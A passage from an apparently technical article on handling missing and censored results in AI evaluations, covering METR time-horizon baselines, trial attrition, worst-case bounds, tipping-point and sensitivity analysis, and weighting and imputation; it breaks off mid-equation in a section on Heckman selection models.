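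For RE-Bench, METR gave people eight hours to get the best score they could, and set the length of every task at eight hours. A model succeeds if it matches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours.

If nobody completes an HCAST task, METR estimates its length. Researchers estimated 21 of the 169 lengths in the original study. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 29% of the current 228 tasks rely on an expert's value, and that METR typically collected only about four human attempts per task. According to the METR post, most of the longer tasks have no human times, so the gaps are concentrated among the tasks that matter most for the strongest models.

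### Why METR leaves out failed attempts

Kwa and colleagues' practical reason is that METR would have needed many more attempts to work out how the chance of success on each task rises with time. Their principled reason is that METR wanted to exclude failures that are weak evidence of how hard the task would be for a model. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The payment scheme made this worse, because people who were stuck could often expect to earn more by guessing quickly and moving on.

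The paper acknowledges that using only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, which makes models look less capable. It says the bias is probably largest on long tasks, where people often succeed less than half the time.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose one task takes people 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100 hours, with every time in each range equally likely. If people stop at about eight hours, the successful times for both tasks fall between 1 and 8 hours, with a geometric mean of about 4. If everyone could finish, the geometric means would be about 5 and 38 hours. Only the success rates, 78% for the first task and 7% for the second, show the difference, and METR's formula does not use them.

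With four attempts at the second task, there is a 75% chance that nobody finishes, in which case METR would estimate the length instead. abstractapplic trusts these estimates even less. METR's data lists the easy version of the task that abstractapplic contributed at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. METR based its estimate mainly on the hours reported by a tester abstractapplic had recruited, and both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. abstractapplic says they reported honestly, but other contributors had the same incentive to exaggerate.

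These errors would make tasks look too long, the opposite of the bias from leaving out failures. When abstractapplic repeated the analysis without the estimated tasks, the long-term trend barely changed, possibly because the models of the time almost never solved those tasks, so errors in their lengths had little effect. If so, the errors would matter more for newer models, whose horizons fall in the range where many task lengths are estimates.

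### People's own time horizon

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a horizon for the human participants, using the same method as for models and counting their failed attempts as failures. It was about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the same paper, so on this measure it had a longer horizon than the people whose times define the scale.

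METR considers the 1.5-hour figure artificially low because so many people failed for reasons related to their pay. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that these human success rates are still a better standard than a fixed 50%, since people also become less reliable as tasks get longer. The paper measures the longest task on which a model succeeds more often than the human participants did. By that standard, GPT-5 outperformed the participants on tasks of up to 4.5 hours, although its 50% horizon was 2.3 hours.

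The proposal replaces one bias with another, because if many participants quit to earn more elsewhere, their success rate is easier to beat than that of people who are trying to finish. The essay acknowledges that the human data is weak and tests how its forecasts would change if the people were more reliable. It still uses METR's task lengths, so it does not correct the bias from leaving out failed attempts.

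### Estimating a length from unfinished attempts

An unsuccessful eight-hour attempt can still provide information, because it may be a censored observation, like an agent's timeout. Suppose ten people try a task. Five finish, in 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours, and the evaluator stops the other five at 8 hours while they are still working. The geometric mean of the five successful times is 3.7 hours, even though half of the people needed more than twice that.

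A simple way to use all ten attempts is to assume that anyone still working has the same chance of finishing in the next hour, however long they have already worked. If λ is the rate of finishing per hour, the chance that someone is still working after t hours is e^(−λt), and the probability density for finishing at time t is λe^(−λt). Each of the five finishers contributes the second expression, and each of the others contributes the first, with t = 8. Multiplying all ten together gives

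L(λ) = λ⁵ × e^(−60λ)

The 60 is the total number of hours worked, 20 by the people who finished and 40 by those who did not. L is highest when 5/λ = 60, so λ is 1/12. The estimated mean time is therefore 12 hours, and the median is 12 × ln 2, or 8.3 hours.

Comparing 12 hours with 3.7 hours exaggerates the correction, because 12 is an ordinary mean and 3.7 is a geometric mean. The geometric mean of an exponential distribution is 56% of its ordinary mean, or 6.7 hours here. A log-normal distribution, which Kwa and colleagues say roughly describes the human times, gives a geometric mean of 7.5 hours. When both figures are geometric means, using all ten attempts about doubles the estimated length of the task.

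The correction assumes that the people who stopped would have finished eventually, at the same rate as anyone else still working at that point. It can overestimate the time if they stopped because they lacked the expertise. METR wants to know how long a task takes someone with the relevant skills. If none of the five people who ran out of time had ever used the programming language, their hours are not evidence of that time, and 3.7 hours is the better estimate. If only two of them lacked the skills, the evaluator should drop those two and keep the other three. That leaves a total of 44 hours for five successes, which gives a mean of 8.8 hours and a geometric mean of 4.9.

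The correction can also be too small. Suppose the five people had each given up after one hour because the task looked hopeless. They would add only five hours to the total, and the mean would be 5 hours. The formula assumes they stopped for an unrelated reason, such as a fire alarm, but their decision to quit was evidence that the task would have taken them much longer. A wrong answer after two hours is even harder to interpret, because the person may have misunderstood the task and might never have found the mistake. Evaluators therefore need to record why each attempt ended as well as when.

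### Which way each choice moves the horizon

METR's curve depends only on the ratio between the model's horizon and the length of each task, so doubling the length of every task doubles the horizon.

| Choice | Effect on task lengths | Effect on models' horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Use only successful attempts | Shorter | Lower |
| Treat failures as attempts that would have succeeded later | Longer | Higher |
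| Use the geometric mean instead of the ordinary average | Shorter | Lower |
| Time outside contractors instead of a project's own staff | Longer | Higher |

The choice of whom to use as the human baseline can matter most. In a small test on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. No statistical correction can settle which of these groups the horizon should describe. METR presents its horizons as a comparison with someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor.

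An error that changes all task times by the same factor shifts every model's horizon but not the measured rate of progress, while an error that grows with task length changes the measured rate too. Suppose the best models' true horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours in 21 months, doubling every 7 months. If timing only successful human attempts has no effect on one-hour tasks but makes eight-hour tasks look like four-hour ones, the measured horizon rises only from 1 hour to 4, which is one doubling every 10.5 months. A safety evaluator who relied on that figure would expect dangerous levels of ability later than they would arrive.

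In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how other choices affect the results. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, about 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Fit a different curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Use only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for other models |
| Cap task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower |
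| Correct for random error in task lengths | About 30% lower, but anywhere from no change to 60% lower |
| Account for people who failed | Not estimated |

Most of these changes lower the horizon, but accounting for failures, which METR did not estimate, would probably raise it. The correction for random error offsets this increase most directly. METR found that 80% of individual human times were within a factor of about three of a task's true length. A task can rank among the longest partly because the few people who finished it happened to be slow, so random error tends to make the longest tasks look too long, while leaving out failures makes them look too short. If accounting for failures doubled the lengths of the relevant tasks, as in the example of ten people, and correcting for random error then took off 30%, the horizon would be 40% higher than the published one.

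METR's confidence intervals do not cover either problem. They reflect the choice of tasks and chance variation in the model's runs, but METR calculates them as if the human times were exact. Fitting a better curve does not help either. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curve predicted held-out results better than the standard method, but they assumed the human times were accurate.

### Developers who did not want to work without AI

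Trials that measure how much AI helps people can also lose participants. In the first half of 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers list tasks they intended to do, then randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results but considers them an unreliable measure of how much AI was helping.

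| Group | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals for the second trial include zero. The change from +19% to −18% also doesn't cleanly measure how much the tools improved, because the first figure covers everyone in the original trial and the second covers only those who came back.

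Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

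These losses happened before METR randomly assigned the tasks, so the comparison is valid for the tasks that remained, but those tasks are not typical of the developers' work. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take the same time without AI. AI would cut the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40. If the developer submits all 60 of the first kind but only 20 of the second, the trial will tend to find a 20% saving. That is correct for the 80 submitted tasks, but the saving over all 100 would be 26%.

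METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds up these developers. This assumes the developers were right about which tasks AI would help with most. METR's earlier trial found that developers' estimates of the benefit could be quite unreliable, so the size of the understatement is hard to judge. The most likely explanation for the missing tasks is still that AI would have saved more time on them, since the developers had used the tools themselves and gave up paid work to avoid doing those tasks without AI.

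Other losses happened after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This makes the comparison itself unreliable, because the finished tasks in the two groups are no longer alike.

Suppose METR assigns 50 tasks to each group, half of which take 2 hours and half 10 hours, and AI doesn't change how long either kind takes. Developers finish all 50 tasks with AI, taking 6 hours on average. Without AI, they finish all 25 short tasks but abandon 15 of the long ones, so the 35 finished tasks average 4.3 hours. The trial would show tasks taking 40% longer with AI, but only because the 15 abandoned tasks are missing from the second average.

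METR considered the unfinished tasks a less severe problem than developers refusing to take part or withholding tasks. It also had trouble measuring time because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

Each of the remedies METR is considering has limits. Higher pay and a shorter, more intensive trial might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving every developer the same fixed tasks would stop them from withholding tasks, but the tasks would be less like their normal work. Assigning each developer to work either always with AI or never with it would give them less reason to withhold particular tasks, but heavy users of AI might be even less willing to join.

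### Analysis by assigned group

Medical trials face the same problem when patients stop taking a drug. The standard remedy is intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers count all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they did not follow the instructions or left before the end. This keeps the groups as similar as random assignment made them at the start.

Suppose a safety evaluator wants to know whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could be misused. The evaluator assigns 100 people to use AI and 100 to use only ordinary web searches, and checks who completes a procedure within eight weeks.

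| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Withdrew | 10 | 40 |
| Stayed but did not complete the procedure | 45 | 20 |
| Completed the procedure | 45 | 40 |
| Completion rate among those who stayed | 50% | 67% |
| Completion rate among those assigned | 45% | 40% |

An analysis of everyone assigned to the two groups gives AI a 5-point advantage, but an analysis of only the people who stayed suggests that AI hinders participants. The people who withdrew from the group without AI were probably struggling, while AI helped similar people in the other group to continue.

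This analysis counts people who withdrew as not completing the procedure. That is accurate for measuring how many people complete it within eight weeks under the trial's conditions, but it may be wrong for estimating what people could do if they were determined to finish. Someone who left to start a new job might have succeeded, and someone serious about making a weapon might not give up as easily as a volunteer. Evaluators should therefore report how many people withdrew from each group and why.

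Analysis by assigned group measures the effect of offering people AI. If some people ignore the offer, this is smaller than the effect of using AI. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing the procedure from 40% to 60%, but 30 of the 100 people in the AI group never open it. The group's expected completion rate is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%, or 54%, so the measured effect would be 14 points rather than 20. Someone assessing the danger from the lower figure might underestimate how much AI helps the people who use it.

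The evaluator can estimate the effect on people who used the AI when offered it by dividing the 14-point difference by the share who used it, 0.7, which gives 20 points. Dropping the 30 people who didn't use it would be a mistake, because they may differ from those who did. The estimate assumes that nobody in the other group used AI and that the offer made no difference to those who ignored it. If some people in the other group secretly used AI, the gap between the groups would shrink further, and the evaluator would have to divide by the difference between the two groups' rates of use.

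The method is harder to apply to METR's productivity trial because the outcome is a time, and an abandoned task has no finishing time. METR could compare the share of assigned tasks that developers finish within two weeks. Every task would count toward that share, but it would show less about how much time AI saves. Or METR could record the hours spent on each abandoned task as a censored observation. This assumes that an abandoned task would have needed about as many more hours as other tasks still unfinished at that point. The assumption is doubtful if developers mainly abandon the tasks that would take longest without AI.

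## Bounds and sensitivity analysis for missing results

An evaluator can use the graded runs to work out which scores are possible, even though those runs don't show how the missing ones would have ended. Economists call this partial identification. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) first works out what can be concluded from the data with no assumption about the missing outcomes, then how far each added assumption narrows the range of possible answers.

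For a pass rate, the first step gives the worst-case range. If w is the missing share and G is the pass rate of the graded runs, the true score T satisfies

(1 − w) × G ≤ T ≤ (1 − w) × G + w

In the 200-run example, this is the familiar 45% to 70%. Any narrower answer has to come from an assumption or from more data.

### Fixing the estimand first

The 50 missing results are 20 crashes, 15 timeouts and 15 refusals. Some of them become known once the evaluator decides what the score should measure.

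| What the score measures | Unknown runs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ability with no time limit and no refusals | 50 | 45% to 70% |
| Ability with no time limit, counting refusals as failures | 35 | 45% to 62.5% |
| Tasks completed within the time limit, counting refusals as failures | 20 | 45% to 55% |
| The same, counting crashes as failures too | 0 | 45% |

The narrower ranges estimate different quantities from the wider ones. A company buying the model as sold can use the third row, but an evaluator who wants to know what the model could do without its safeguards must still use the first. Evaluators should therefore choose which quantity to estimate before they see how wide each range is.

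### The tipping point between two models

The model in the example, model A, can be compared with a hypothetical model B that has a grade for all 200 runs and passes 110 of them, or 55%. Model A's complete-case score of 60% looks better, but it has only 90 recorded passes, so it is ahead only if more than 20 of its 50 missing runs would have passed. That pass rate, 40%, is the tipping point, the assumed value at which the conclusion changes. If timeouts and refusals count as failures, model A can only tie, and only if all 20 crashed runs would have passed.

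Statisticians developed tipping-point analysis for clinical trials in which patients drop out. Liublinska and Rubin, in *Enhanced Tipping-Point Displays*, describe a grid with one axis for each group in the trial. Each cell represents a possible number of successes among the missing patients in each group, and its colour shows whether the trial's conclusion would still hold. In their simulated trial, 9 outcomes are missing in one group and 27 in the other, so the grid has 280 cells. The same grid works when both models have missing runs. If 10 of model B's passes had gone missing instead, model A's missing runs would need to include at least 11 more passes than model B's.

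The basic grid does not show which cells are likely, so Liublinska and Rubin add historical success rates and predictions from several statistical models. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) reports that drug regulators increasingly request tipping-point analyses, and recommends first comparing the patients who left with those who stayed.

An evaluator with two models can make that comparison using model B's results on the 50 items where model A's results are missing. Suppose each model made one attempt at each item.

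| | Model B passes 15 of the 50 | Model B passes 35 of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Model B's pass rate on those 50 items | 30% | 70% |
| Model B's pass rate on the other 150 | 63% | 50% |
| Model A's pass rate on the other 150 | 60% | 60% |

In the first case, the missing items look hard and model A trails on the items that both models finished, so it probably should not rank first. In the second, the missing items look easy and model A leads by 10 points on the rest, so it could quite plausibly have passed more than 40% of the missing runs. This check does not account for crashes that depend on how model A approached an item, because model B may have approached it differently.

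An evaluator can also use the causes of the missing results to guess how many would have passed. If 9 of the 15 refusals, 10 of the 20 crashes and 1 of the 15 timeouts would have passed, the total is 20 and the models tie. An evaluator who thinks those guesses are reasonable should not announce a winner.

### Adding one assumption at a time

If the evaluator assumes that the missing runs would have done no better than the graded ones, the missing runs' pass rate is at most 60%, and the range for model A narrows from 45–70% to 45–60%. This assumption is reasonable for timeouts, since agents that are stuck tend to run longer. It is harder to defend for refusals, because a model may decline a task that it could easily do. The opposite assumption, that missing runs would have done at least as well as graded ones, gives a range of 60–70% and puts model A ahead of model B. The ranking therefore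 depends on which assumption the evaluator chooses, and it is unsupported if the evaluator has no evidence for that choice.

Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility says that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented medical study in which 21% of outcomes are missing. The treatment raises the risk of a bad outcome by about 17 percentage points, but an analysis that ignores patients with missing outcomes finds an increase of 13.5 points.

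| Assumptions | Range for the increase in risk |
|---|---|
| None about the missing outcomes | −7 to +35 points |
| Patients whose data are missing for reasons related to the outcome have at least the usual risk | Just below 0 to +33 points |
| The same, and at most 80% of the missing data are of that kind | +3 to +29 points |

Only the last row shows that the treatment is harmful, so a reader who doubts the 80% figure should doubt that conclusion too.

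An evaluator can often get a figure like that 80% from crash logs. Suppose timeouts and refusals count as failures, and the logs show that a host machine's reboot caused 10 of the 20 crashes. If the reboot affected runs at random, those 10 are uninformative and can be left out. The pass rate is then between 90 and 100 out of 190, or 47% to 53%, instead of 45% to 55%. If the reboot mostly affected long runs, the 10 have to stay in. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (Jiang and Ding, 2018) also uses the type of missing data to tighten worst-case bounds, in a study of HIV prevalence in Malawi.

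Random assignment can also narrow the range. Suppose the evaluator had randomly split the 200 runs between two servers, and one server lost far more results than the other.

| | Runs | Passes | Missing | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 50% to 60% |
| Server 2 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40% to 80% |
| Both | 200 | 90 | 50 | 45% to 70% |

If the servers differ only in how many results they lose, the true pass rate is the same on both, apart from sampling error. It must then lie in both servers' ranges, which overlap from 50% to 60%. Manski points out that data can refute this kind of assumption. If the ranges did not overlap, and chance could not explain the gap, the servers would have to be affecting the pass rate itself. Data can never refute an assumption about the missing runs alone, such as that they do no better than the graded ones.

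### Sensitivity curves

An evaluator can recalculate the score for a range of assumed pass rates among the missing runs, rather than defend a single assumption, and plot the results as a sensitivity curve. For model A, the curve is the straight line T = 45% + 0.25 × M, where T is the recalculated score and M is the assumed pass rate.

| Assumed pass rate of missing runs | Difference from graded runs | Model A's score | Lead over model B |
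|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −60 points | 45% | −10 points |
| 20% | −40 points | 50% | −5 points |
| 40% | −20 points | 55% | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 60% | +5 points |
| 80% | +20 points | 65% | +10 points |
| 100% | +40 points | 70% | +15 points |

The slope equals the missing share, so a model that lost only 2% of its runs would have an almost flat line. The second column is often the easiest to judge because it shows how much worse the missing runs would have to be than the graded ones. Here, their pass rate would have to be 20 percentage points lower to erase model A's lead. The analysis plans for two Alzheimer's trials, evoke and evoke+, included the same idea, according to *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease*. The method fills in missing outcomes with predicted values, then adds penalties to find the point at which the trial's conclusion would change.

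### Adding sampling error to the range

The ordinary 95% confidence interval for model A runs from about 52% to 68%. It describes how much the 60% might vary if the evaluator repeated the test with new items, but it uses only the 150 graded runs and assumes the 50 missing runs are like the rest. The worst-case range allows for any outcome in the missing runs but ignores the chance variation from which items were in the test.

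*Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) shows how to combine sampling error with the uncertainty from missing results. The lower end of model A's range is 90 passes out of 200 (45%), with a standard error of 3.5 points, and the upper end is 140 out of 200 (70%), with a standard error of 3.2 points. The obvious method is to extend each end by 1.96 standard errors, which gives an interval of 38% to 76% that has a 95% chance of containing the whole worst-case range.

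Most readers care about the true score, not the whole range, and an interval meant to cover only the true score can be slightly narrower. When the range is wide, the true score can be close to only one of its ends, so the interval is only at risk of missing it on that side. The analyst can then extend each end by the one-sided value of 1.645 standard errors, which gives 39% to 75%. As the missing share falls toward zero, the two ends meet and the multiplier has to rise back to 1.96. Imbens and Manski give a formula for the values in between, and with 4 of 200 results missing, the multiplier is about 1.75. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that their general result relied on an unstated condition about how precisely analysts can estimate the width of the range, and offered alternatives for when it fails.

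Pollsters face the same problem when people do not answer. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose replacing the usual margin of error with one that includes the worst possible bias from nonresponse. Mean squared error is the sampling variance plus the squared bias, and their total margin is the square root of its largest possible value. When nothing is known about the missing answers, the midpoint of the range is the best single estimate by this standard. For model A, the midpoint is 57.5%, with a total margin of about 13 points. The complete-case score of 60% has a standard error of only 4 points but a total margin of about 15.5 points.

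Sampling error also makes the tipping point a range rather than a single value. If the results of models A and B are independent, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 9 points for any fixed assumption about the missing runs. Model A is then clearly ahead only if more than 76% of its missing runs would have passed, and model B is clearly ahead only if fewer than 4% of those runs would have. Between those values, the difference is within the margin of error. Comparing the models item by item could narrow the range, since both attempted the same items.

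*A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* shows the same pattern in a simulated patient registry. The estimated treatment benefit disappeared if the missing treated patients were 7.2 points worse off than predicted, but the confidence interval already included zero at 4.7 points. The known differences between patients who responded and those who did not were 4 to 6 points. If the missing treated patients were worse off than predicted by a similar amount, the estimate would probably stay positive but might lose statistical significance.

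### Claims that a dangerous capability is absent

A developer trying to show that its model cannot do something dangerous hopes for no successes. If the model succeeds in a share p of attempts, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this 95% upper limit on the success rate the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites medical researchers who recommend reporting such a limit for complications that have not yet occurred, because seeing none does not mean that the risk is zero.

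The rule covers only graded runs, and up to all m ungraded runs could have been successes. Suppose an evaluator plans 300 attempts to break into a network, of which 290 fail and 10 crash without a grade. The developer wants to claim that the success rate is below 2%.

| Treatment of the 10 crashed runs | Possible successes | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
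| Leave them out | 0 of 290 | 1.0% |
| Leave out 9 that crashed before the agent started, and treat the other as unknown | 1 of 291 | 1.6% |
| Treat all 10 as unknown | 10 of 300 | 5.6% |

If the crashes hid two successes, the claim would fail, because 2 out of 300 has an upper limit of 2.1%. The two common treatments both support the claim, and neither shows that the crashes matter. Reading ten crash logs takes much less effort than running hundreds more attempts, and here it is enough to uphold the claim.

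Running more attempts would not solve the problem if the same share kept crashing. With 30,000 planned attempts and 1,000 crashes, the upper limit is still about 3.5%. An evaluator who makes no assumption about missing runs cannot certify a success rate lower than the share of runs that are missing.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treated claims that a capability is absent as a one-sided statistical test. The evaluator sets a threshold for the success rate and tests whether k successes in n independent trials are few enough to conclude that the true rate is below it. They found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. Any missing results would further weaken the support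 for such claims.

One of their refinements is to check the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough, which reduces the number of trials by up to 40% on average when the capability is absent. Another is to correct for testing several capabilities at once, since each extra test is another chance to conclude wrongly that a capability is absent. This correction increases the number of trials required. With ten capabilities, the simplest version (Bonferroni) allows each test a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%. The rule of three then uses 5.3 in place of 3, so 300 attempts at each capability without a success give an upper limit of 1.8% instead of 1.0%.

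Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. One example compares a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time with one that does so 0.5% of the time, on a test of 520 harmful prompts. A result with no harmful answers is nearly 14 times as likely from the safer model, which is strong evidence that the tested model is the safer one. But each harmful answer roughly halves that ratio. If four results were missing, less than 1% of the test, all four could have been harmful, and the full results would then slightly favor the more dangerous model.

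For rare harms, even one missing result can cancel the evidence from a benchmark. Kaur calculates that finding no harmful answers in 100,000 prompts can halve the odds that a model has a given harm rate rather than half that rate, but only if the given rate is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. At that rate, one hidden harmful answer would double the odds, returning them to their starting value. Kaur concludes that claims about rarer harms need evidence other than benchmarks.

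Even a complete set of failures is weak evidence about conditions that the evaluator did not test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success proves that the model has an ability, so evaluations establish a lower bound on what it can do, and real-world use may bring out more. Under an AISI template for arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous, confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. When runs are missing, the result to compare with that threshold is the upper end of the range, which in the example is 5.6% rather than 1.0%.

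### The objection that the ranges are too wide

Many statisticians consider worst-case ranges impractical. Jiang and Ding write that such ranges are often too wide to be informative, and Rubinstein and colleagues say the same about studies with a lot of missing data. A range of 45% to 70% is too wide to rank models A and B. Its endpoints also seem implausible, since hardly anyone would expect all 50 missing runs to pass or all 50 to fail.

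Manski (2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*) argues that a precise figure resting on an indefensible assumption is worse than a range. Manski calls the temptation to publish such a figure "the lure of incredible certitude", and thinks scientists give in because the profession and the public both reward strong conclusions. People who disagree about the missing runs can also still accept a range. If someone finds its ends far-fetched, they can say which pass rates they consider plausible for those runs, and anyone can then read the resulting scores off the sensitivity curve.

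The objection is right about the ranking, but a wide range can still settle other decisions. If a safety policy requires stronger safeguards at a score of 40%, model A needs them whatever happened in the missing runs. If the threshold is 65%, the missing runs could change the decision, and the evaluator knows to investigate them. Many ranges are also narrow. Epoch AI's bound for the 16 items it removed from SWE-bench Verified was only 3.2 points wide. With no safeguard in place, the missing grades for Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack left a range of 66% to 75%.

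A range that is too wide for a decision is mainly a reason to collect more data. According to Manski's *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, strong conclusions conflict with credible ones for a given set of data, but better data can ease the conflict. For model A, each missing run that the evaluator resumes and grades narrows the range by half a point.

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) used a language model's guesses about missing outcomes to tighten the bounds, without assuming that the guesses were accurate. In a partly simulated customer-service dataset, this narrowed the bounds by about 89% on average. An evaluator could ask a model to read the transcript of each unfinished run and predict whether it would have passed. But methods of this type usually require that, among runs with the same true outcome, the guess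 does not depend on whether the result is missing. A crash that cuts the transcript short could easily violate this assumption, because the model would have less information about the runs whose outcomes are missing.

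## Weighting, imputation and selection models

A worst-case range consists of two numbers, but a leaderboard usually shows one. Several statistical methods correct the complete-case score and produce a single estimate. All of them make assumptions about the missing runs, and the simpler ones assume that results are missing at random.

### Weighting

Suppose the evaluator in the 200-run example had rated every item as easy or hard before testing model A.

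| | Planned runs | Graded runs | Passes | Pass rate of graded runs | Weight per graded run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 95 | 76 | 80% | 1.05 |
| Hard | 100 | 55 | 14 | 25% | 1.82 |
| All | 200 | 150 | 90 | 60% | – |

Hard items make up half of the plan but only 37% of the grades, so the complete-case score of 60% is too high even if nothing else is wrong. Inverse-probability weighting restores the planned mix by dividing each graded result by the chance that a run of its kind gets a grade. Let N be the number of planned runs, Rᵢ be 1 if run i has a grade and 0 if not, Yᵢ be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and πᵢ be the chance of a grade. The weighted score is

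(1/N) × Σ Rᵢ × Yᵢ / πᵢ

Here the weighted estimate is (76/0.95 + 14/0.55) / 200, or 52.7%. An evaluator who has recorded more than a difficulty rating can estimate πᵢ with a logistic regression, as the National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) explains.

The method assumes that within each group, the missing runs would have passed as often as the graded ones. The 15 refusals could easily break this assumption. Suppose they were all on hard items, and the model refused only when it had found a correct answer but judged it too dangerous to give. All 15 would have passed if the model had answered. If the 30 hard runs that crashed or timed out are typical of hard runs, the true pass rate on hard items is 29 out of 70, or 41%, and the true score is 61%. The weighted estimate would then be off by 8 points, and the uncorrected 60% would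 be almost right by luck.

Weighting also needs some graded runs of every kind. Claude Fable 5.1 almost always refused LatchBio's tasks about pathogens, and no weighting of its zebrafish results can show how it would have done on them. Having very few grades in a group is nearly as bad. If only 4 of the 100 hard runs had a grade, each would count 25 times, and a single extra pass would raise the overall score by 12.5 points. Analysts can limit the weights by merging groups, but the runs in a merged group are less alike.

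### Protection against one wrong model

An evaluator can combine the weights with a prediction gᵢ of each run's chance of passing. The estimate is the average over all planned runs of

gᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − gᵢ)

The first term is the prediction, and the second corrects it using the graded runs. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the estimated probabilities that runs are graded are correct.

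| Assumed chance of a grade | Predicted pass rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% easy, 55% hard | 80% easy, 25% hard | 52.7% |
| 75% for every run | 80% easy, 25% hard | 52.7% |
| 95% easy, 55% hard | 60% for every run | 52.7% |
| 75% for every run | 60% for every run | 60.0% |

In the last row, both models ignore difficulty, so the method just returns the complete-case score. The National Research Council warns that double robustness does not guarantee good performance when both models are wrong. Double robustness also does not correct the bias from the refusals described above, because neither model contains any information about the unobserved answers.

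### Multiple imputation

Imputation fills in the missing outcomes. The crudest version assigns each missing run its more likely outcome. For model A, the 5 missing easy runs count as passes and the 45 missing hard runs as failures, for a total of 95 passes out of 200, or 47.5%. This is 5 points below the weighted estimate, mainly because about a quarter of the missing hard runs should have passed under the same assumption.

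Drawing each missing outcome at random, with an 80% or 25% chance of a pass, removes that bias. But the completed table then contains 50 guesses that look exactly like results, so any standard error computed from it is too small. Multiple imputation repeats the process to measure how much the guesses matter:

1. Draw a plausible pass rate for each group. With 14 passes in 55 graded hard runs, the rate for hard items could be 20% in one draw and 31% in the next.
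2. Use these rates to draw an outcome for every missing run.
3. Calculate the score and its variance from the completed table.
4. Repeat the first three steps S times, for example ten.
5. Average the S scores to get the estimate.

The total variance is

V = W + (1 + 1/S) × B

where W is the average variance within a completed table and B is the variance of the scores between tables. For model A, W corresponds to a standard error of 3.0 points, which is what an evaluator who filled in the gaps once would report. The scores also vary between tables by about 2.0 points. With many tables, the combined standard error is √(3.0² + 2.0²), or 3.6 points.

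Seaman, White and colleagues (2012), in *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting*, note that imputation generally gives more precise estimates than weighting but requires more modelling. Imputation needs a model of the missing values, while weighting needs only a model of which results are complete. A poor model of either kind can cause serious bias when a lot of data is missing.

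Imputation can use partial evidence. If the log records that an agent's code was passing eight of ten unit tests when its container crashed, the evaluator can impute the outcome from other runs that had reached the same point. The assumption that outcomes are missing at random is then more believable, because it only has to hold among runs with similar progress.

### Heckman's selection model

Selection models try to estimate how strongly missingness depends on the unseen outcome. Economists developed them for problems such as wages, which are on record only for people who have a job. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1979, used two equations. In an evaluation, Yᵢ could be the share of unit tests that an agent's code passes in run i:

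Yᵢ = Xᵢβ + Uᵢ

Dᵢ = Zᵢγ + Vᵢ

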